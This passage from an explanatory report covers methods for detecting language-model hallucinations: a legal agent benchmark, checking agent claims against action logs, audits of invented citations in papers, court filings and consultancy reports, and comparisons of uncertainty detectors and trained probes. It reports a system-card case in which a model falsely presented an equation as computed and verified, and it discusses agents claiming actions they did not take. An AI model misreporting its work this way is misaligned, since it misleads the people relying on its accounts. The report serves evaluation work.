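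Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks agents' legal work against each task's source files. The 120 tasks come from the legal AI company Harvey. In a public example, the agent reviews contracts for an acquisition and writes a report for the deal team. Three language models grade each document against a list of criteria, and a further check compares it with the source files. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, while minor errors do not affect it. The overall score is the average share of graders who find that a document meets every criterion, after these deductions.

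| Agent, at maximum effort | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark passes more of the criteria than the other three models but has by far the most material hallucinations, which the criteria alone would not show. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the closed-book AA-Omniscience test, but in this test it has about 12 times as many material hallucinations as GPT-6.2 Astra. Closed-book results are therefore not a reliable guide for a buyer who needs a model to work from documents. Artificial Analysis does not report how often the hallucination check is right.

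An assessor checks a model's claims about its actions against the log, where the software around the model records each command, opened file and result. Suppose an agent reports that it read twelve contracts and recalculated the totals. The log should show twelve opened contracts and a calculation. If it shows only eleven contracts, the claim is false.

Forkast describes a case from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it was neither. Checking the equation against a textbook might not have exposed the false claim, because an equation can be right even if nobody has verified it.

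A complete log is better evidence than a web search, because a missing entry means the action did not happen. It is less useful for judging how well the agent did the work; for example, an entry for an opened file does not prove that the agent used its contents.

### Tests with missing inputs

Assessors can also catch false claims about files and tools by referring to an attachment they have not provided or asking the model to use a tool it does not have. A sound response points out what is missing. Any description of the absent file is a fabrication, so the assessor does not need to research the facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls these failures "input hallucinations", a term that covers both invented content and claims to have unavailable tools.

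The same method works for images. The Decoder reports an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images they had not supplied, without telling it the images were missing. The model scored higher than when they told it to guess. A good score on an image benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model used the images. Repeating the benchmark without them shows how many points a model can earn from the text alone. The researchers also found that a model may rely on the image for everyday photographs but not for X-rays, so a hospital would need to run the test on the kinds of images it uses.

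### Limits and cost

Claim checking works only where suitable evidence exists. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that this excludes most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasts. An assessor cannot verify a forecast before the event, but can check the figures it is based on. Private or very recent facts may not appear in any public source, and a checker that counts insufficient evidence as failure will penalise a model for reporting them correctly.

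Some judgements can be partly checked against records. The medical-records company Wisedocs has a benchmark question about what the length of a patient's pain relief after a procedure suggests about the cause of the pain. No sentence in the record answers it, so Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* tells its model graders to check each date, visit number and conclusion against the record, and not to pass an answer just because it is coherent overall. A clinician may still have to decide whether the inference is sound.

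Evidence can also be wrong or out of date. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave conflicting counts of the awards a director had won for a film. A cited research paper may be disputed, or later work may have overturned it.

Thorough checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut the cost to $42 but lower accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. People are slower, and the two students in the HALLUHARD study needed about ten hours to check ten answers.

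Assessors can save money by checking only a sample of claims. Fan and colleagues checked five random claims from each answer, which also prevents a long answer from counting more than a short one. Assessors can use a sample to estimate how often a model makes unsupported claims, especially if they correct for the checker's errors. A sample is not enough for a court filing or a medical note, where a single unchecked claim could do serious harm.

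## Finding invented citations in papers, court filings and reports

Citations are the easiest part of a text to check for hallucination, because a cited work either exists or does not. Most academic papers and court judgments have a unique reference number, and databases list them by title, author or date. A checker can look up thousands of references without interpreting them.

A lookup reliably catches only invented works, but citations can be wrong in other ways. Suppose J. Moreno and P. Lind published a real article called "Comet Records of Small Observatories" in 2014.

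| Fault | Example | Result of the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | A. Hale, "Provincial Observatories and Their Comets", 2016 | Not found |
| Corrupted details | Jane Moreno, "Comet Records from Small Observatories", 2015 | Usually found, so the errors pass unless the checker compares every detail |
| Unsupported claim | The correct reference, attached to a statement the article does not make | Found, so the checker has to read the article as well |

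It is not always clear whether a citation is invented or a corrupted reference to a real work. Fortune (2026) reported that a detection company had found hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although each had been assigned at least three reviewers. Some of the cited works were entirely made up. Others combined parts of several real papers, or slightly changed the details of one real paper by dropping a co-author, rewording the title or guessing a first name from an initial. If a checker accepts only exact titles, it will flag many real works, but loosening the match will let some invented ones through.

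### Real works with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how often models get the details of real papers wrong. They gave three models with web search the title and lead author of 931 papers and asked for full references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Some errors were isolated, such as a wrong page number. In other cases the model described a different work, so the title, authors and journal were all wrong.

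Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones, even though the models could search the web. The researchers conclude that models still rely heavily on memory, although search engines may also have been slow to index the newest papers.

A program that copies the publisher's record avoids most of these errors. When the researchers had the models correct their first attempts against such records, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

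Checkers need to allow for several correct versions of a reference. Of the 997 papers first sampled, 13% had both a preprint (a version posted online before formal publication) and a published version. In quantum computing, the figure was 45%. A checker that knows only the journal version may mark a correct preprint reference as corrupted.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of invented citations. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections. The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist, and narrowed down the suspect references in stages.

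| Stage | What the researchers did | References still unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| First lookup | Searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted close matches | 4.9% |
| Filtering | Used the language model GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were probably not academic works | 2.33% |
| Second lookup | Extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search | 1.54% |
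| Google Scholar | Accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title | The final "unmatched" group |

About 1.7 million references reached the last stage. Some of those that failed it were real works that are missing from every database or whose titles were too garbled to match. Such failures also occurred before chatbots existed. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose sharply, so the researchers treated the earlier rate as the normal level of error, subtracted it, and attributed the rest to hallucination.

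The method can estimate how many references are invented, but it cannot prove that any particular one is. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 references could not be matched before 2023 and 90 cannot be matched now. The estimate is that 40 of the 90 are invented, so someone who picked one of the 90 at random and called it invented would be wrong more often than right.

The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

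| Collection | Contents | Excess unmatched rate | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They assume that the trends up to August continued until December. Their estimate also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. The researchers examined a random 10% of its recent papers, and the count of 8,140 appears to be scaled up from that sample.

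The most important assumption is that the normal error rate would have stayed the same without chatbots. If authors had started citing more works that databases do not cover, the excess would include genuine references. That is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because unmatched references are more frequent in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance and in fields where such wording is common.

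Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It misses citations that pair a real title with invented authors, and it can miss an invented title that several papers have already cited. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely a lower bound.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore unreliable. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, an editor who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

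### What moderators and journals miss

Moderators, helped by automated tools, screen papers before arXiv posts them. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected ones and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation. As a detector of these references, moderation would therefore have a sensitivity of about 21%. But moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and they probably reject many of the papers containing such references for other faults. The 78.8% figure also relies on the same subtraction as the main estimate, applied to both accepted and rejected papers.

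Journals appear to catch an even smaller share. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This estimate covers only preprints that were later published, so it omits any that journals rejected because of their references. It also depends on distinguishing invented works from genuine ones missing from databases, which authors would have no reason to remove.

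Once published, an invented reference can make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues identified a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A checker that accepts any entry as proof that a work exists will pass these references.

### Court filings

No comparable audit exists for courts, so the record includes only cases that somebody noticed. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a public tracker for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it had 101 entries by 3 November, including disputed ones. The count can't be turned into a rate, because many lower-court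 decisions are never published.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The search also covered other problems, such as witness statements written with AI.

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment called *R v J*. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who found that the judgment did not exist. The check was simple, but nobody outside the CPS could have made it during the previous five months because they did not have the record.

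The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, decided in 2009. In its judgment of 29 October, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory". But *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges held that the error did not affect the outcome. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the legal principles attributed to *R v J* were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. An invented case can therefore be cited for a correct statement of the law.

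In an earlier extradition case, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) relied on two non-existent judgments in a document dated June 2025, and a second document repeated them. A judge gave permission for the appeals that September, but the error emerged only in early 2026, when lawyers on both sides separately failed to find the judgments. The CPS said the citations had probably come from AI but blamed its own lawyer for not checking them. It then reviewed 78 other cases handled by that lawyer and found no similar errors. These details come from Sweeting's (2026) judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*.

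Booth (2025), in *Lawyers warned over use of AI*, reports that 18 of the claimants' 45 citations in a claim against Qatar National Bank were fictitious and that many of the others contained bogus quotations. Looking up case names would not have exposed those quotations, because the other 27 cases were real. Finding them requires checking each quotation against the text of the judgment.

### KPMG's report on AI

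In June 2026 the consultancy KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report about customer service and AI agents, after the detection company GPTZero found errors in it. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* says an automated search for suspect citations led its investigators to the report. GPTZero sells the tool it used, so it gains from such discoveries, but the Financial Times verified the errors.

Of the 45 citations in the report, 5 were accurate, 28 (most of the faulty ones) referred to real sources but altered details, and 12 were too vague to judge, according to Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Decoder adds that some had no matching original. A check of only whether each source existed could have passed 33 of the 45.

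The report also made false claims about how organisations used AI. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that four of these organisations, including the bank UBS and the National Health Service, told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions were wrong. The organisations knew what systems they had, so they could answer questions that a search of published sources might not have settled.

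Like KPMG, the large consultancy PwC has been affected. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* describes hallucinations in PwC reports, and the Financial Times and other publications confirmed them.

### False accusations

A failed lookup can lead to a false accusation that an author invented a source. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the filtering and second lookup cleared more than two-thirds of the references that failed the first lookup. If 0.4% of references are invented, which is close to the arXiv figure, and a tool flags the 4.9% that fail a first lookup, only about 8% of its flags would be right even if it caught every invented reference.

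Databases are especially likely to lack news articles, papers in small journals and works in languages other than English. A fair check therefore involves searching more than one database, searching by author and reference number as well as title, and giving the person who cited the work a chance to produce a copy. The federal court in the Cleveland case asked the lawyer for copies before reaching a conclusion. In the *R v J* case, both sides agreed that the cited decision did not exist.

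Proving that a cited work does not exist does not show that AI invented it. In a 2025 housing case against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five non-existent judgments. Green (2025), in *A close reading of the “AI” fake cases judgment*, noted that the cases had the dull, believable names of everyday cases. Many people suspected AI, but Regan (2025), in *The insider*, wrote that there was no accepted explanation of where they had come from.

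The evidence is also incomplete in the two best-known cases of 2026. The High Court's judgment on *R v J* does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that the citation was understood to come from an AI summary in an internet search, while the CPS referred only to internet research. In the KPMG case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

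An author can also include an AI-invented reference without using AI, by copying it from someone else's reference list. After a thorough search, an assessor can report that a cited work does not exist, but needs other evidence, such as drafts, chat records or an admission, to say how the citation arose.

The wrong person can be blamed for a false citation even when everyone agrees that it is false. In the extradition case, the CPS told the court that its barristers had not noticed the invented judgments until the other side pointed them out, and the draft judgment repeated this. In fact, the junior barrister could not find the judgments and had warned the CPS shortly before the other side did. The CPS corrected its account in June 2026, and the final judgment records that the barrister had raised the problem.

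## Warning signs from repeated answers, probabilities and internal activity

Claim checks and citation lookups need outside evidence, which may not exist or may take too long to find. Other detectors look for warning signs in the model itself. They assume that a model is usually less certain when it invents an answer than when it recalls one. Because they don't compare the answer with the facts, they can miss wrong answers the model is certain of and flag correct ones it is uncertain of. A high risk score is therefore only a reason to check the answer more closely.

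The choice of detector depends on what the assessor can see. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. It computes those probabilities from thousands of intermediate numbers, which make up its internal activity.

| What the assessor can see | Warning sign | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model states low confidence, or its repeated answers disagree | Stated confidence, SelfCheckGPT |
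| Token probabilities | The model gave its own words a low probability, or divided its probability among answers with different meanings | Perplexity, semantic entropy |
| Internal activity | The numbers inside the model resemble those that accompanied earlier hallucinations | SAPLMA and other trained probes |

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *OpenHalDet*, a comparison of detectors, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) show a model its own answer and ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. The risk score is one minus that rating, or 0.5 if the reply contains no usable number. But the model generates the rating like any other text, so a model that makes up a date can also make up a confidence of 0.95.

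A related method, self-evaluation, prompts the model to label its answer correct or incorrect, then uses the probability of that label. It therefore needs token probabilities as well as text.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. The model answers the question several more times at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. A second language model then estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict each sentence of the original answer.

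Suppose a model writes one sentence saying that the invented Calder Observatory opened in 1931 and another saying that it closed in 1972. Five new answers all give 1972 for the closure, so the estimates for that sentence are close to 0. Only one of the five gives 1931 for the opening, and the other four give 1932. If the estimates for the opening date are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, their average is 0.74. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the highest sentence average becomes the score for the whole answer, so one doubtful sentence is enough to flag it.

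A method that needs less computation is to measure how similar the repeated answers are. *HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average similarity over all pairs of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If five give one date, three give another and two give a third, 14 pairs agree, or 31%. However, many versions compare words rather than meanings, so "1932" and "in the early thirties" would count as different.

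### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own words. Only one answer is necessary. If the answer has *T* tokens and the model gave token *t* the probability *p*ₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Perplexity has a minimum of 1, when every token has a probability of 1, and rises to 2 if every token has a probability of one half.

Perplexity depends heavily on phrasing. Suppose a model gives the year 1931, treated as a single token, a probability of only 0.2. If the whole answer is "1931", its perplexity is 5. If the year comes at the end of a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each had a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is only 1.19. The year has the same probability in both cases, but the predictable words around it lower the perplexity and hide the model's uncertainty about the year.

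High perplexity can also be harmless. A model may give the same fact consistently but have several good ways to word it, each with a fairly low probability.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with the problem of wording by comparing meanings. The model answers the question several times. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups, and puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. The last step is to calculate

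*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Suppose ten answers about the observatory's opening fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Number of answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| It opened in 1931 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| It opened in 1934 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning. The figure isn't a probability of error. An assessor has to choose a threshold by testing the method on answers already known to be right or wrong.

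If all ten answers were 1931, they would form one group with a share of 1. Because ln 1 is 0, *H* would be 0, which indicates the lowest possible risk, although every answer is wrong. Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors, and neither can any other method based only on disagreement between answers. Such errors may be common where the training data repeat the same mistake.

Repeated sampling can also miss less consistent errors by chance. If a model wrongly answers 1931 nine times in ten, five repeated answers will all be 1931 in 59% of trials, and ten will all be 1931 in 35%.

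Disagreement can also occur without any error. Asked to name a founder of the observatory, a model might say Edith Crane five times and her sister Ruth five times. Both answers are right, but the entropy is 0.69. Answers that differ only in detail also fall into separate groups, because "It opened in March 1932" implies "it opened in 1932" but is not implied by it.

The table gives every answer equal weight. Li and colleagues instead weight each answer by the probability the model gave it, and use equal weights only when the probabilities are missing. The equal-weight version needs only the text of the answers.

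### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is hallucinated. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is one of the best-known probes. To train such a probe, an assessor collects answers and has someone label each as correct or hallucinated. The assessor then runs the answers through the model and records the numbers from one layer, either for the last token or averaged over the whole answer. With these numbers and labels, the assessor trains a classifier to recognise combinations that tend to accompany hallucinations, then tests it on labelled answers that were not used in training.

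Labels are necessary because the classifier can only learn from examples how the numbers relate to truth or error. It does not always need many examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that two probes came close to their best performance on one dataset with about 250 labelled answers.

Assessors must run a model themselves to record its internal activity, so the model must be open. Most commercial models are available only through an API, which accepts text and returns a reply. A probe is also specific to its model, because the same position in another model's list of numbers can mean something different.

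A probe may not work on new material, even on the same model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe, DRIFT, on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on all six. When trained on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, it had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect), but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. When trained on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied documents, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually rated sound answers as riskier than hallucinated ones. An assessor therefore needs labelled answers from the setting where they will use the probe.

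### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Scores from different tests are seldom comparable, so Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the same answers. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote these answers for 17 datasets covering factual questions, summaries, mathematics, computer code and other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, and the researchers left out abstentions.

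The table gives the range of each detector's average AUROC across the four models. The time is for 100 answers from the smallest model and includes any extra answers the detector needs, but not labelling.

| Detector | Access | Average AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.58–0.64 | 11 seconds |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Text | 0.62–0.70 | 441 seconds |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.65–0.73 | 5 seconds |
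| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 174 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.58–0.62 | 444 seconds |
| SAPLMA | Internal activity | 0.73–0.78 | 5 seconds |

Stated confidence is weak on average. It scored 0.83 on trivia questions with one Llama model but was close to guessing on several other tasks. Self-evaluation does better, perhaps because it uses a probability. Reasoning may also help, since the model writes about 68 tokens before its verdict, compared with about 3 for a confidence score.

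No family of detectors was best in every case. The text-only methods averaged between 0.61 and 0.68, depending on the model. Methods that use internal activity had the highest average on three of the four models, and methods that use probabilities were slightly ahead on the fourth. For summaries, however, the text-only methods had the highest average on both Llama models.

Greater access to the model therefore helps only if the detector uses it well. SAPLMA scored well above the text-only methods, but CCS, another probe, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60. CCS uses labels only to decide which end of its scale indicates risk. Perplexity, which takes almost no extra time, outperformed semantic entropy on all four models.

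Detection scores depend as much on the task as on the detector. SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 at spotting wrong tool calls by agents, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries, where no detector exceeded 0.70. Some of the tests were also very small. One set of programming problems had only 33 answers for the smallest model, and the 95% confidence interval for perplexity's score on that set runs from 0.30 to 0.77.

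Li and colleagues also use the test results to decide which end of a detector's scale indicates risk, so no AUROC in their tables falls below 0.5. A detector that ranked answers backwards and scored 0.40 would appear as 0.60. This makes weak detectors look better than they would in use, when nobody has the correct answers needed to set the direction.

Even the better averages are modest. Suppose the scores of fabricated and sound answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the assessor accepts false alarms on 10% of sound answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 37% of the fabrications, and one with an AUROC of 0.65 would catch about 23%. If 50 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, the better detector would catch about 19 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so about 16% of the answers it flagged would be fabricated.

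### Tests that give the answer away

A weak detector can do well on a flawed test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and ran a few of them on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

Four of the datasets come with ready-made correct and hallucinated answers, and the researchers report that both appear in the prompt. The tested model writes nothing, so the detector works from how that model processes text it didn't write. One of the four is HaluEval, whose hallucinated answers came from ChatGPT. Belikova and Rykov warn that such artificial errors may carry traces of how they were made, so a detector that finds them may still miss a model's natural mistakes.

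To test for such traces, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that only compares an answer's wording with that of the reference answer. Its AUROC on HaluEval is 0.98 without any access to the model, which shows that hallucinated and correct answers there are easy to tell apart by their wording. However, a real detector wouldn't have the reference answer, so the baseline's score doesn't prove that other detectors use the same clues.

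DRIFT, which compares internal activity at four layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. Most of the original result evidently came from how the test was built.

Probes still did best on two other datasets. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, they scored 0.75 and 0.73. Most methods that don't use labels scored much closer to random guessing.

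Some of these results are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself in places. According to the text, the wording baseline is no better than guessing on HaluBench, but the main table gives it 0.77. If the table is right, wording alone distinguishes many of HaluBench's hallucinated answers from its sound ones, and the probes' 0.91 may partly reflect those differences in wording.

The text also reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, the hardest dataset, but the main table lists one method at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. Activation variance measures how much internal activity changes across repeated answers, and a score of 0.78 would make it by far the best detector on that dataset.

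Activation variance has another strange result, 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the model repeats popular myths with confidence, so its activity varies less when it is wrong. That is consistent with semantic entropy missing errors that a model repeats consistently. But the explanation is incomplete, because the method includes a classifier trained on labelled answers, which would normally learn that low variance means a higher risk of error on this dataset.

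The results for methods that rely on repeated answers may also be unreliable. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench over the 12 models, well below its results in OpenHalDet. The paper describes ten random samples per question, but its technical notes give a temperature of 0 for all text generation. At that setting, a model produces practically the same answer every time. If the notes are right, SelfCheckGPT had almost no disagreement to measure, and its low scores are weak evidence that it works poorly.

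### Why the two comparisons disagree on RAGTruth

RAGTruth matters to assessors because many products answer from supplied documents. SAPLMA scores between 0.70 and 0.78 on it in OpenHalDet but 0.46 in PARALLAX. An assessor who relied on the OpenHalDet scores would expect SAPLMA to be useful, but the PARALLAX score suggests it is worthless.

| | OpenHalDet | PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.70–0.78 | 0.46 |
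| Perplexity or average token probability | 0.62–0.74 | 0.52 |
| Who labelled the answers | GPT-4o-mini | Human experts |
| Who wrote the answers | The tested models | Probably older models |
| Tested models | Four, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | One, with 70 billion |
| SAPLMA's classifier | Small neural network | Logistic regression, a simpler method |

Chance and scoring rules explain little of the gap. PARALLAX tested on 100 of its 500 RAGTruth answers, so the margin of error is roughly 0.12 either way, which still leaves SAPLMA well below 0.70. OpenHalDet's rule on direction would raise SAPLMA's score from 0.46 to 0.54.

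The classifier is unlikely to be the main cause either. Perplexity and average token probability rank answers the same way and involve no training, but their results also differ between the two studies. Something about the answers or the labels probably affects both kinds of detector.

A likely cause is who wrote the answers. RAGTruth's experts labelled its published answers before Llama-3.3-70B existed, so if PARALLAX used those labels, other models must have written the text. In that case, the probe recorded Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity as it processed another model's text, and the token probabilities measured how much that text differed from what Llama-3.3-70B would have written. Neither directly measures the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. In OpenHalDet, the detectors examined answers that each model had written itself.

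But a comparison on HaluEval suggests that authorship is not the whole explanation. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, SAPLMA scored 0.80 in OpenHalDet and DRIFT scored 0.62 in PARALLAX, although the two probes do equally well on HaluBench. The studies may have used different amounts of training data. OpenHalDet had about 6,000 HaluEval answers for training and 2,000 for testing, while PARALLAX's main HaluEval test used 500 answers in all.

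Labels may explain some of the remaining difference. According to Belikova and Rykov, RAGTruth's labels distinguish obvious from subtle errors, and contradictions of the source from unsupported additions. GPT-4o-mini might overlook a subtle addition that an expert would mark. If so, the errors it labels would be mostly obvious ones, which are probably easier to detect. A model grader can also make systematic mistakes, such as judging long answers more harshly, and a probe can learn that pattern instead of learning to detect hallucinations.

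Model size seems to matter less. OpenHalDet did not run Llama-3.3-70B on RAGTruth, but the SAPLMA probe scored 0.81 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on trivia questions with that model, so probes can work on it.

Settling this would require running the same probe on the same answers, once with experts' labels and once with GPT-4o-mini's. Until someone does that, neither figure is a safe prediction for a new product.

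Papers can also use the same name for probes trained in different ways. MIND, another probe, averages about 0.75 in OpenHalDet but scores between 0.48 and 0.67 in PARALLAX. OpenHalDet trained it on labelled answers, whereas PARALLAX followed MIND's original design more closely and trained it on labels derived from the model's own uncertainty.

### Scoring by word overlap

Many studies decide whether an answer is correct by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects the apparent quality of detectors. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinated.

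If the reference answer is "Opened in 1932", the wrong answer "Opened in 1931" shares two of its three words and scores 0.67, so it passes. The right answer "The observatory opened to the public in the spring of 1932 after more than a year of building work" scores only 0.27 because most of its words are not in the reference, so it counts as a hallucination.

Three people judged 200 answers, including cases where word overlap and a model grader gave different labels. They agreed with only 40% of the hallucination labels from word overlap, compared with 74% of those from the model grader. Both methods found about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. Because the sample included so many disputed cases, both methods' labels might match people's judgments more often on ordinary answers.

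Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors with both kinds of label, using answers from two open models, Mistral and Llama, on three sets of questions. Perplexity had the largest drop, with its AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.58 for Mistral on questions from real Google searches. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but that figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower value. Measured from the starting value, the drop is about 31%. For Llama, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.79 on trivia questions.

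Part of the problem is that long answers score badly on word overlap even when they are right, so a detector that reacts to length appears to find hallucinations. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, an AUROC measured against word-overlap labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Length is also a warning sign, since wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer, even when the model grader judged which answers were wrong. The average length of ten repeated answers had an AUROC of about 0.72 with Llama and 0.71 with Mistral. A more complex detector based on internal activity did better than length with Llama (0.75) but worse with Mistral (0.69). Semantic entropy did better than length with both models (0.77 and 0.73), and its scores changed less than most detectors' when the labels changed.

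Semantic entropy performed well in a study by Janiak and colleagues but poorly in OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues. Both studies tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions from the same dataset, but it scored 0.83 in the first and 0.71 in the second. Janiak and colleagues used ten repeated answers instead of five and counted refusals as hallucinations instead of leaving them out. Either difference could affect the score, so a detector's name and dataset are not enough to predict its performance.

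### With access only to an API

An assessor who can use a model only through an API cannot train a probe on its internal activity. The main options are to compare repeated answers, calculate the equal-weight version of semantic entropy, or ask the model about its own answer. Asking the model to state its confidence takes the least computation, but the result is a poor basis for a decision. Repeated answers are usually more informative, provided the API allows some randomness. However, generating them multiplies the computation needed for each question, and the detector also has to compare them.

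If the API returns token probabilities, perplexity is worth trying because it needs no extra answers. The probabilities also allow self-evaluation to produce a graded risk score. Without them, an assessor can still use the model's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", but this gives only two risk levels.

Researchers can also run the closed model's answers through a separate open model and examine the open model's internal activity. Belikova and Rykov note that this changes the signal and that researchers should report it. The open model's activity may reflect unfamiliar wording or its own gaps in knowledge, and PARALLAX's results on RAGTruth may show how poorly this method can work.

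Neither OpenHalDet nor PARALLAX tested closed commercial models, so their figures are only a rough guide to what an assessor will find. A trial on the product itself is more useful. The assessor could label a few hundred of its answers, then check whether a detector predicts those labels better than answer length alone. If it doesn't, the extra work of running it is hard to justify.

A detector that passes this trial can help decide which answers go to a claim checker or a human reviewer first. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the answers with low risk scores, because errors the model repeats every time will get low scores too.

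## How far automated and human graders can be trusted

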